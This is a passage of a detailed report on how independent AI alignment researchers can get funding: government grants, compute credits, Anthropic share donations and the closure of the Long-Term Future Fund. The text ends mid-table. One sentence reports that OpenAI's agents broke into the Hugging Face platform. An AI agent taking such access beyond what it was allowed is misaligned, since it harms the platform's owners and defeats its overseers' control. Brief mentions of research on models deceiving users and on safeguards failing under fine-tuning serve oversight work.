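UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) contains two rather different answers about affiliation. UK AISI first defines an eligible person as someone with an employment contract at the host for the whole grant, a rule that stopped most doctoral students from leading a project. Later, in replies to questions from an online briefing, it writes that independent researchers are welcome and that it will usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money, though another reply leaves the pairing to be decided case by case.

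The form was written as if applicants already had a host organisation. They had to give its name and legal registration number and confirm that they had authority to apply on its behalf. A researcher who had read only the main guidance could reasonably have concluded that they were ineligible. The answers that would have reassured them appeared on 13 August, two weeks after the launch and four weeks before the deadline.

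Under these terms, none of the 60 awards was a direct grant to an individual, because the agreements and payments went to host organisations. Some projects may still have unaffiliated leaders whom UK AISI matched with a host, but its announcement gives no number. All three projects it describes at length belong to universities or an established non-profit.

The programme suited experienced independents better than beginners. UK AISI said it had no preference between a large team and one person, but that people without evidence of successful research were less likely to get funding. It also refused to pay for training. Jay Bailey's application to the LTFF for a retraining grant would have been rejected here for both reasons.

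### Overheads, checks and late payment

Grantmakers call a host's rent, accounting, legal advice and similar costs *overheads*. ARIA lets an organisation outside academia claim overheads of 25% of its labour costs and 5% of its external costs. If a small charity employs a researcher for £60,000 and spends £10,000 on outside services, it can add £15,500, for a total of £85,500. The researcher may get an office and payroll services in return. A host can instead calculate its own rate and justify it to ARIA, which is easy for a university but may be harder for a new charity.

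Before paying anyone, UK AISI checks the host's legal registration and finances and looks for signs of fraud. A body that sells goods or services may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain British government subsidies over three financial years, though charities and universities are generally exempt. A host has little reason to go through these checks for one person's stipend.

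Alignment Project recipients typically have monthly calls with the institute, report on agreed milestones and write a final evaluation. They must also keep records to justify the staff time they charge. ARIA requires its grant recipients to obtain a report from a registered outside auditor, but they can include the fee in the budget.

The timing of payments may be a worse problem for a person without savings. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after the host has spent the money and reported on its progress. If a project costs £7,000 a month and each payment arrives a month after the claim, the host will have spent £14,000 by the time it receives the first £7,000. A university could easily cover this, but a researcher's own new company might be unable to pay its founder. UK AISI would consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

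Decisions were slow too. The institute planned to inform applicants in November 2025, about two months after the deadline, but announced the awards on 20 February 2026. Some winners knew earlier, since the ELLIS Institute announced its award on 10 February. Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback. Those working alone, without colleagues to ask what went wrong, may send much the same proposal to the next funder.

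### Getting in as a collaborator, employee or founder

The simplest way for independent researchers to get around the affiliation rule was to join a project led by someone else. Collaborators on an Alignment Project grant could be individual consultants from outside the host. The host received the whole grant, paid the collaborator under its own contract and was responsible if the work went badly. Similarly, ARIA has one lead applicant submit the proposal and name the other participants as subcontractors.

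Working as an outside collaborator on a university's grant can pay an independent researcher well. If a university wins £450,000 and sets aside £40,000 for six months of outside help, the collaborator earns about as much as from a typical LTFF stipend and has a research team to talk to. But the collaborator must find a willing professor before the deadline and then work on a question they both care about. The collaborator therefore gives up some independence in John Wentworth's stricter sense, which includes setting one's own agenda.

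An organisation could also hire the researcher for the length of the project. UK AISI required project leaders to have an employment contract, and it allowed grants to pay salaries on fixed-term contracts. A charity could therefore make an independent researcher eligible by employing them for a year, and the researcher might keep their own agenda. The difficulty is persuading the charity to agree before it knows whether the grant will be awarded.

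A third option was to found a company. The coalition included investors, and the forum post *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* describes amounts from $100,000 for a new venture up to $1–2 million. A non-profit received a grant, while a company could receive investment in exchange for shares. Investment suits someone who wants to sell a product, such as software for monitoring AI agents. A mathematician with no product in mind would do better to look for a host.

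### The missing second round

In February 2026, UK AISI promised to open another round of *The Alignment Project* that summer. By August, its website stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had spent the spring looking for a host institution therefore had no new round to apply to. The word "academic" suggests that independent researchers may also find the other grants harder to get.

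Several of the people behind the first round had meanwhile left UK AISI. Irving and two colleagues from its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving is backing. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, but neither UK AISI nor Resolution has linked the two.

Resolution will not directly replace the grants. Its founders write in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they plan to hire experienced researchers and not, for now, people who need substantial mentoring. They worry that recruiting experienced people may reduce opportunities for those at an earlier stage, and they are considering regranting later.

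### Foresight's offices and Thinking Machines' credits

The Foresight Institute is closer to the LTFF in the size of its grants and in whom it accepts. Individuals, teams and organisations can apply to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme for money, office space, computing or any combination of the three. Grants are typically between $30,000 and $100,000. Sharing an office with other researchers also makes independent work less isolating.

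The main restriction is that Foresight strongly prefers people who will work regularly at its hub in San Francisco or Berlin, or at least come for intensive visits. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

Foresight's 2026 call covers much more than alignment, including computers that communities own and control, cooperation between people and AI systems, insurance against AI risks, nanotechnology and whole-brain simulation. Foresight wants projects that have small budgets, use AI for much of the work and produce results within one to three years. An alignment researcher would fit best under the cooperation and accountability topics, although Foresight gives smaller sums for two of them, human empowerment and AI insurance.

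The deadline was 31 October 2026 and the review takes about three months, so applicants can expect an answer around the end of January 2027. If applicants agree, Foresight can share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's new grant platform. One application may then reach two sets of evaluators, which saves work for researchers who have no staff to write applications.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, made a narrower offer in August 2026. It will give safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing models further. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests work on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. One proposed experiment would train a model in defensive cybersecurity and then measure how much it had improved at both defence and attack. Others would test whether safeguards survive further training,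 or investigate why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in general.

Credits are valuable for this kind of experiment. The largest Tinker award is worth more than four times the LTFF's computing grant to Andrei Alexandru. But credits can't cover living costs, and theorists have little use for them. They are most useful to researchers who also have a stipend or who do research outside a paid job.

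### Arguments over public and company money

Supporters of the government programmes can point first to their size, though how large they look depends on what is counted. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, an AI policy publication whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The article called the British money a meaningful addition. Alexander Berger's broader figure for Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding is almost four times as large. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* described £15 million as not huge. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2025 came to more than four times the Alignment Project's enlarged budget.

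Governments also attracted people whom existing funders had seldom reached. An economist at Yale can explain a British government grant to a department head more easily than one from a fund linked to effective altruism. Institutions in 42 countries applied to a programme only weeks old, which suggests that the government's name helped, though the large awards must have too. The coalition's cloud computing also attracted applicants, since few university departments can pay for large experiments on AI models.

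People often worry that such programmes favour subjects academics already study. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the research agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad, with information theory, game theory and cognitive science on the list. UK AISI writes in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately concentrated on areas the AI safety community underrates.

The theoretical agenda was an advantage for independent researchers. ARIA and UK AISI actively sought mathematics, whereas Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had discouraged conceptual work. Research like Kosoy's therefore suited a British public grant better than the largest private one. The obstacles were employment rules and late payments, which are easier to change than a funder's research preferences.

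Company money raises a different concern, that AI developers may steer outside research away from questions that could embarrass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all belong to the Alignment Project's coalition and have a commercial interest in how people judge the safety of AI. UK AISI's guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company funder could have marked down proposals on such questions.

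OpenAI responded to this worry in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its contribution. It says its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the programme fund more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI joined after the applications were in, and another charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant, both of which support this claim. OpenAI also argues that outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans, since today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. The awards to economists and mathematicians fit that argument reasonably well. However, the assurance about selection covers only OpenAI and one round, and UK AISI left any restrictions on publishing results to be settled project by project.

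Thinking Machines' credits tie the research more closely to the donor, because researchers can spend them only on the company's own service. The company also releases open-weight models, so favourable findings about their safety would help its business. Its suggested topics do include uncomfortable ones, such as how much harm a determined attacker could do with a released model. A researcher who found something damaging could publish it, but might hesitate if the next experiment depended on more credits. Unlike someone with a salary, an independent researcher might have no way to pay for computing elsewhere.

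## Anthropic shares become a source of grants, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion at the price of the company's initial public offering in November 2026. By comparison, OpenAI offered $10 million in its 2023 fast grants. Anthropic employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds to their gifts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Alignment researchers therefore have good reason to expect some of this money, but the shares must pass through several intermediaries before they can fund a researcher, and many of the donors may prefer other causes.

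### From a share to a stipend

An Anthropic employee can fund alignment research by pledging some of her shares, and the company adds shares of its own when she donates them. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company contributes Class N stock. These shares carry no votes, but under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they otherwise have much the same rights as ordinary Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity that only wants cash therefore loses little by receiving Class N shares.

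The engineer can put all these shares into a *donor-advised fund*, an account for money or shares that a donor has already given to charity. Anthropic works with several companies that run such accounts, including Daffy. She can't take the shares back, but she can decide later which charities to recommend. American law sets no deadline for payouts, so her gift can stay in the account for years.

Someone also has to sell the shares. There were few chances to do so before Anthropic went public, and restrictions on selling will continue well into 2027. Once the account holds cash, an adviser may suggest recipients. Much of the money could go to causes other than AI safety at this stage, because the same advisers and donors also support vaccines, cash for poor households and animal welfare.

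Finally, the account pays a charity. It can't send a stipend directly to a researcher, because American tax law penalises payments from donor-advised funds to individuals. An independent researcher therefore needs a fiscal sponsor, or a charity such as Manifund that collects donations and makes its own grants. Researchers who apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) face much the same obstacle.

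### What the company adds

The size of Anthropic's match depends on when the employee joined. Weinberg reported the terms in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* in October 2026. For staff who joined by 2024, the company gives three shares for every one they donate, on up to half of their shares. For later hires, it gives one share for every one they donate, on up to a quarter. The table shows the most that each group can do with $1 million of shares.

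| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic adds | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Charity receives | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 |

An early employee who gives up half of her shares can thus direct twice the value of her entire holding to charity. Six gifts of that size would nearly equal the $12.16 million that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out across all its causes between January 2022 and April 2023.

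The terms also favour the people most likely to care about alignment. Early staff came largely from the AI safety community, and they probably hold bigger stakes because they joined when the company was worth far less. It was worth $4.1 billion in spring 2023. An engineer who joined in 2026 from an ordinary technology company has a weaker incentive to give and may never have heard of independent alignment research.

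### The founders' pledge and the February share sale

Anthropic says that its co-founders promised 80% of their shares to charity when they started the company in 2021. They could keep that promise without funding any alignment research. The pledge became widely known in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive, mentioned it in a long public letter. His stated reason was inequality. He feared that AI would concentrate wealth enough to "break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent this, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

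The value of the pledge has changed so quickly that any figure needs a date.

| Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| Forbes's estimates of their wealth, January 2026 | about $21 billion |
| Private valuation of $380 billion, February 2026 | about $38 billion |
| Offering price, November 2026 | about $112 billion |

The founders' promise did not change between January and November. Investors simply put a higher price on the company.

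In February 2026, less than two weeks after the $380 billion valuation, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that buyers were reportedly struggling to find willing sellers because many employees expected the company to become more valuable. Waiting was a reasonable choice for someone planning to donate, and by November the shares were worth more. But waiting also delayed any donations from those shares, which was a problem for researchers who needed money for rent in March.

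### The stock market debut and the limits on selling

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold shares to investors at $83 each, and the first trade was at $111.50. With about 13.4 billion shares, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price. By the end of the next day, the price was $88.30, which valued the company at about $1.2 trillion. Nolan gives a higher value of $1.76 trillion for the close of the first day, perhaps because that figure also includes shares that employees can still acquire through options.

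Anthropic's shareholders could not sell all their shares as soon as the company went public. Companies going public usually ask existing shareholders to accept a *lock-up*, a period in which they may not sell, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Officers, current and former staff, and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Four more releases of 303 to 353 million shares each follow between 15 December and 2 February. These four releases total about 1.3 billion shares, roughly 8% of the 15.5 billion that the lock-up agreements cover.

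A much larger release of about 1.7 billion shares comes just after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Others follow roughly every two weeks after each report until all the shares are unrestricted. Pollard writes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. So even a donor who had already chosen a charity might have to wait, and the share price could be quite different by then.

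Some employees could give before that, from shares the lock-up released early or from accounts they had funded in previous years. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told Pollard that people working in AI were already giving and that he expected this younger generation to give quickly. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, was less sure. He told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and need time to work out what to do. He still expected the founders to honour their commitments eventually.

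### The planned Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic itself also plans to give away shares. In October 2026, its *Investing in the public benefit* announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half of a set baseline. At the offering price, the first 5% would be worth about $56 billion.

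The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gives the example of helping workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The recipients and the rules for running the fund were still undecided in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

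Alignment researchers have little reason to count on this fund. Anthropic says it does its own AI safety research inside the company because that work has both commercial value and public benefit, and it wants the fund to do things the company cannot. Grants to outside safety researchers could fit that description, but Anthropic did not propose them in its announcement.

### Promises, gifts and grants already made

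Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's calculation that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good through the founders' pledge, the planned fund, and the staff's pledges with their match. If each founder owns about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes estimated early in 2026, the founders' pledge accounts for 10% of the shares. The fund accounts for another 5%, which leaves about 5% for the staff's pledges and the match. About half of employees take part in the matching programme.

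| Commitment | Approximate value at the offering price | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | A promise, with no published timetable |
| Public Benefit Fund | $56 billion | Proposed in October, subject to stockholder approval |
| Staff pledges and company match | $55 billion | A mixture of promises and completed gifts |
| Grants to alignment researchers | no public total | Depends on each donor |

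The third row matters most to independent researchers because it includes charities that already hold shares and donors who know the field. It is also the least certain figure, since it comes from subtracting two estimates from a rounded total. Anthropic's percentage does not separate shares staff have promised from those they have already given.

Some of the promises are fairly weak. Amodei and at least two colleagues have publicly promised, through the organisation Giving What We Can, to give away a tenth or more of what they earn, but nobody can enforce that promise in court. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that the movement had long worried about its members' values drifting, and that this had happened even to some of its leading figures. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and another severe critic of the movement, expected most of the staff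 to keep their word.

### Ransohoff's estimate

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Nan Ransohoff, who runs a public-goods programme at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), published in May 2026, she calculated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. She started from holdings worth roughly $370 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns 26% of OpenAI, had a stake worth about $220 billion at the time, and the holdings of Anthropic's founders and staff made up most of the rest.

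The lower figure corresponds to giving away a tenth of the $370 billion each year. To reach $100 billion, donors would have to give away 27% annually, or the assets would have to grow to $1 trillion while donors kept giving a tenth. American foundations often pay out closer to 5% a year, which would come to $18.5 billion.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reached a similar figure of about $40 billion a year, which he said was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* considers a payout of around 10% plausible, because these donors may want to spend faster than earlier ones. But it warns that the estimate depends on the value of two volatile companies,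 so the true range is much wider than a single figure suggests.

None of these totals is for AI safety alone. In its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion on the field in total by mid-2026, and suggests that the same amount could now arrive every year. That would be about 14% of Ransohoff's lower figure or 5% of her higher one.

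In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) built a model that narrows the total according to how much donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. A simplified version with invented percentages illustrates the method. Suppose donors can sell half of the $370 billion and give away a tenth of the proceeds in a year, or $18.5 billion. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $1.85 billion. If independent researchers receive 1% of the field's money, they get $18.5 million, enough for about 260 people at $70,000 each. If they receive 0.1% instead, the money pays for about 26 people, the same reduction that a 90% fall in Anthropic's share price would cause.

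### Competition from other causes

Charities in other fields began to prepare for the money in 2026. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty, arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so more households could receive transfers. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) collects proposals from experts on global health, including one for a worldwide vaccination effort. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* calls it plausible that a tenth of the new giving will go to sub-Saharan Africa.

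These causes have an advantage over independent researchers because they can show a donor what another million dollars would buy and can usually spend it through an existing organisation. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many of these donors, called the money a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Anthropic employees who believe the company spends plenty on alignment might well agree.

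Some of the money that does go to AI causes is spent on politics. By early 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who favoured AI regulation, and the company had given $20 million to a group that supports such candidates. But donors can't make political contributions from a donor-advised fund, so shares they have already put into one must go to charitable work.

### The advisers and foundations

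An engineer with $2 million in a donor-advised fund can ask a specialist adviser for help. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom have billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar help to large donors. An independent researcher mainly needs to know whether these advisers accept applications from people without an organisation.

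Astralis came closest in 2026. With Macroscopic Ventures, another funder of AI safety, it opened a call for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* addresses "researchers, writers, builders and conveners". The first form was meant to take under an hour, and applicants could expect a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. But the subject was mainly policy, most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the call closed on 23 October. A request for $42,000 to spend six months on interpretability would have been too small and off topic.

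Longview mainly serves donors, and neither it nor the OpenAI Foundation is known for giving stipends to individuals who apply on their own. The OpenAI Foundation's stake made up about 60% of the assets in Ransohoff's total. But the foundation is a single institution, so applicants who don't interest its staff can't try another donor there, as they might among Anthropic's employees.

More money may even lead to fewer open calls. Coefficient Giving closed one so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them. This takes more staff time per dollar, but Coefficient Giving thinks it leads to important projects that nobody would otherwise have proposed. The approach works well for researchers whom the staff already know, while others depend more on funds that take applications from anyone. Several new small-grant funds were preparing in 2026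 to receive money from AI employees.

### Paid by the company they study

Many alignment researchers study Anthropic's models and might be funded by grants that come from its shares. Some also think the company is dangerous. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was trying to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to its original aims.

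A researcher who agrees with Adler but is funded by an Anthropic engineer has a reason to keep quiet. Donors may also avoid funding such researchers. Transformer quoted a forum user who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and warned that charities taking their money could look like lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer thought it unlikely that much would go to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations.

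The usual defence is that the donors are individual employees, not the company. There may be more than 2,000 of them, and they disagree with one another, so offending one does not necessarily offend the rest. A donor also cannot take back a gift that is already in a donor-advised fund. This defence is good for grants already paid but weaker for renewals, because the donor still chooses where the rest of the account goes. An early employee who makes the largest gift eligible for matching also keeps half of her shares, so she loses money if a researcher's findings hurt the company.

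Some organisations deal with the problem by refusing the money. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. The problem is pressing for Anthropic too, because its safety policy recommends that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviews.

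METR has other supporters, so it can refuse a donation more easily than a researcher living on one six-month stipend. The risk also varies with the work. A mathematician such as Vanessa Kosoy is unlikely to publish a result that embarrasses Anthropic, but someone testing whether Claude deceives its users might do so at any time. A fund that pools money from many donors and makes its own decisions would protect the person testing Claude better than a personal gift would, if some of its donors were from outside the industry.

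### More donors, but few people to advise them

Until 2026 a few rich people paid for most alignment research, and their preferences affected what researchers studied. Thousands of new donors might broaden the field. Coefficient Giving asked for more funders in October 2025, saying others could correct its blind spots. Berger has said he doesn't expect the organisation to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

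However, these donors resemble the old ones. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. The new donors may also take advice from the same few people. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. Distributing $1 billion a year would make each of them responsible for $17–33 million, which would strengthen the existing preference for organisations that can take millions at a time.

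Employees could avoid this by choosing recipients themselves. Many have friends in AI safety and understand the technical work better than a professional adviser to the rich. Wenar, despite his doubts about effective altruism, was enthusiastic about employees spending money to improve their own industry, where they are the experts. A donor who knows a researcher's work could support it through a fiscal sponsor within weeks, even if advisers thought the idea odd. This would help independent researchers in San Francisco and Berkeley more than those elsewhere, who are less likely to know anyone at Anthropic.

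### If AI shares fall

Chen's first question to grantmakers in November 2026 was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their main competitors were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft, who was generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low". The commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

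A 10% chance of an 80% fall is an expected loss of only 8%, which a large foundation could easily absorb. For an independent researcher, however, it means a 10% chance of a fall in which most grants may stop at once, because the older funders are exposed to the same companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally, but its value still depends on the share price. Stan makes a related point about outside scrutiny. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If money from AI shares pays for more work of this kind, the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their valuations.

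A gift of shares can lose value quickly. An account with $2 million of Anthropic shares at the opening price held about $1.58 million by the end of the second day of trading. After an 80% fall from the opening price, it would hold $400,000. Selling early removes this risk but means missing any further rise, and the lock-up prevents many donors from selling before the spring.

A crash in Anthropic's share price would probably do less damage to existing grants than the collapse of FTX did. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio and wrote an early post on Anthropic's donors, argues that nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately. A researcher who had received a year's stipend in advance could keep it, but one whose funder had promised the second half from shares it had not yet sold would be in much the same position as the Future Fund's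 unpaid grantees.

One person replied to Chen that money for AI safety would be worth less after a crash, because a collapse in AI companies would probably mean that progress had slowed. Chen agreed that this was possible, but gave the counterexample of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, in which case AI would keep advancing while much of the safety money disappeared. According to another comment, some Anthropic employees think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, researchers who lost their grants would be looking for ordinary jobs in a recession.

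## The Long-Term Future Fund closes and others take over small grants, 2026

Independent researchers who know nobody at Anthropic or Coefficient Giving depend on funds that consider applications from strangers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the best known of these in alignment for nine years. On 11 August 2026, its managers announced they were closing it. The same day, EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, opened the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, had already launched Lightcone Commons in July, a platform where several funders choose from one pool of applications.

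The LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. The average grant was about $43,000. The fund made two-fifths of the grants (327, worth $12.16 million) in the sixteen months to April 2023 that Bergal and colleagues described, which was about a seventh of its lifetime.

### Why the managers stopped

In 2023 the LTFF had less than $1 million in reserve and was putting good applications on hold. When it closed in 2026, it had about $3.7 million, enough for more than six months of grants at the rate it was recommending them in its leanest period, so lack of money does not explain the closure. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), and cautioned that other managers might disagree with some of them.

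Parikh pointed first to the growth of other funders. Few people made grants for AI safety in 2017. By 2026, others ran large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and training, and new funds regularly asked the LTFF's managers for advice. But he also wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction. He and his colleagues set aside a quarter of their remaining money for a new fund for this purpose, which suggests that the larger programmes had not fully replaced the LTFF.

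The managers also had other work that they thought would do more good, such as Habryka's platform. Parikh doubted that a shortage of hours for evaluating grants was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He worried more that the field was slow to notice and act on important, underrated ideas. Full-time grantmakers spend little time running organisations or doing research, so he thought they rarely develop deep opinions of their own. For this reason the LTFF had relied on part-time grantmakers.

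That choice had led to long waits for applicants in 2023, when Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, wanted more full-time staff. Parikh accepted that full-time staff are better at processing many small grants. Someone asking for six months' living costs may well prefer a prompt answer from a generalist to waiting longer for an expert.

His last reason was that he no longer wanted to work within the limits set by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that EA Funds belongs to, though he thought its caution was reasonable. CEA could easily handle most LTFF grants. However, many of those that excited Parikh most were legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation, and he named grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. These took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was limiting which grants he considered so that they would suit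 CEA's operations.

The Transformative AI Fund has the same host as the Long-Term Future Fund and can make the same kinds of grants. Parikh said that the difficulty came from his own preferences and would not carry over to the new fund, and that CEA and EA Funds were improving their procedures. A new manager may mind the constraints less. But a grant to an individual requires the same legal work whoever approves it, so applicants will notice a difference only if the new procedures work.

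### Dividing the remaining money

The LTFF's managers kept control of about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for people who had already applied and for other projects within the fund's scope. They planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, where Habryka listed the LTFF as a funder for about $2 million, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the LTFF's ordinary process. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Parikh thought this division would let the managers finish without lowering their standards much.

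The LTFF had sent Lightcone Commons the proposals of applicants who had agreed to share them, so those applicants did not need to apply again. The managers promised an answer to everyone with a pending application. They might also pass a promising proposal, even one they had rejected, to the Transformative AI Fund, and would tell the applicant if they did.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time. He previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and before that worked on AI in venture capital and finance. When the fund launched, he was recruiting a second grantmaker, and Parikh had agreed to advise them. EA Funds hopes to repeat the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after it hired a full-time head.

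The fund mainly supports technical safety research and AI governance, along with related training and forecasting. Unlike the LTFF, it considers work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. According to the donation page *Transformative AI Fund*, it supports individuals and the training of researchers, and its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. A six-month stipend of $42,000 is well within that typical range, but was slightly below Open Philanthropy's usual range in 2025.

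The $1 million seed grant would cover only 23 such stipends or six grants of $150,000. The LTFF recommended more than that every two months, even when it was short of money. Lundin believes the new fund could spend several times as much and is asking donors of all sizes for more, so early applicants' chances depend partly on his fundraising.

Lundin wants the fund to accept applications year-round and answer them quickly. He knows that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. But he declined to publish a response-time target until his team could meet it, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. He promised quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those reports rather than its launch announcement.

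### Whether the field lacks organisations

Lundin argues for small grants mainly as a way to start new organisations. He expects far more philanthropic money to arrive, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate, and argues that only organisations that can hire people and run projects can absorb it. Fellowships, courses and retraining grants already help individuals enter the field, but there is much less support for starting an organisation.

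Lundin accepts that nobody can produce good founders on demand, but he thinks more people would try to start organisations if it were less risky. A would-be founder usually has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. A first grant of $25,000 may decide whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small. If he is right, the small grants of 2026 will create the organisations that can use much larger grants later.

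The growth of the mentorship programme MATS supports this argument but also shows one of its limits. Open Philanthropy is the kind of large funder that Lundin thinks often misses new projects, but its first grant to MATS was ten times the size of his example. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders itself through Project Tailwind.

Lundin's argument about timing is weaker. He notes that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected other donors to give more later, and he wants a similar surge for AI. GiveWell, though, is known for recommending health programmes with measured results. Coefficient Giving's decision supports spending early on charities that are ready to grow, but it is poor evidence that a dozen untested AI projects would use the money well.

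A researcher who doesn't want to start an organisation can still apply, but how well they fit depends on their plans. A new six-month interpretability project is early-stage work. Retraining like Jay Bailey's is eligible, though Lundin counts such grants among the help that already exists. The worst fit is someone like John Wentworth, who has worked independently since 2019 and might want another year of funding for the same research. His project is no longer new and is unlikely to become an organisation with millions of dollars to spend.

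The fund's openness to unexpected ideas, however, could help independent researchers. Lundin expects many of his best grants to go to projects he would not have known to ask for. He also accepts that most grants will achieve little and that a few great successes must justify the rest. An alignment theorist working alone could be one of those successes, if the fund's staff value an important result as highly as a new organisation.

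### Lightcone Commons' first round

Lightcone Commons is much larger. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka listed the funders who had tentatively agreed to take part in the first round.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
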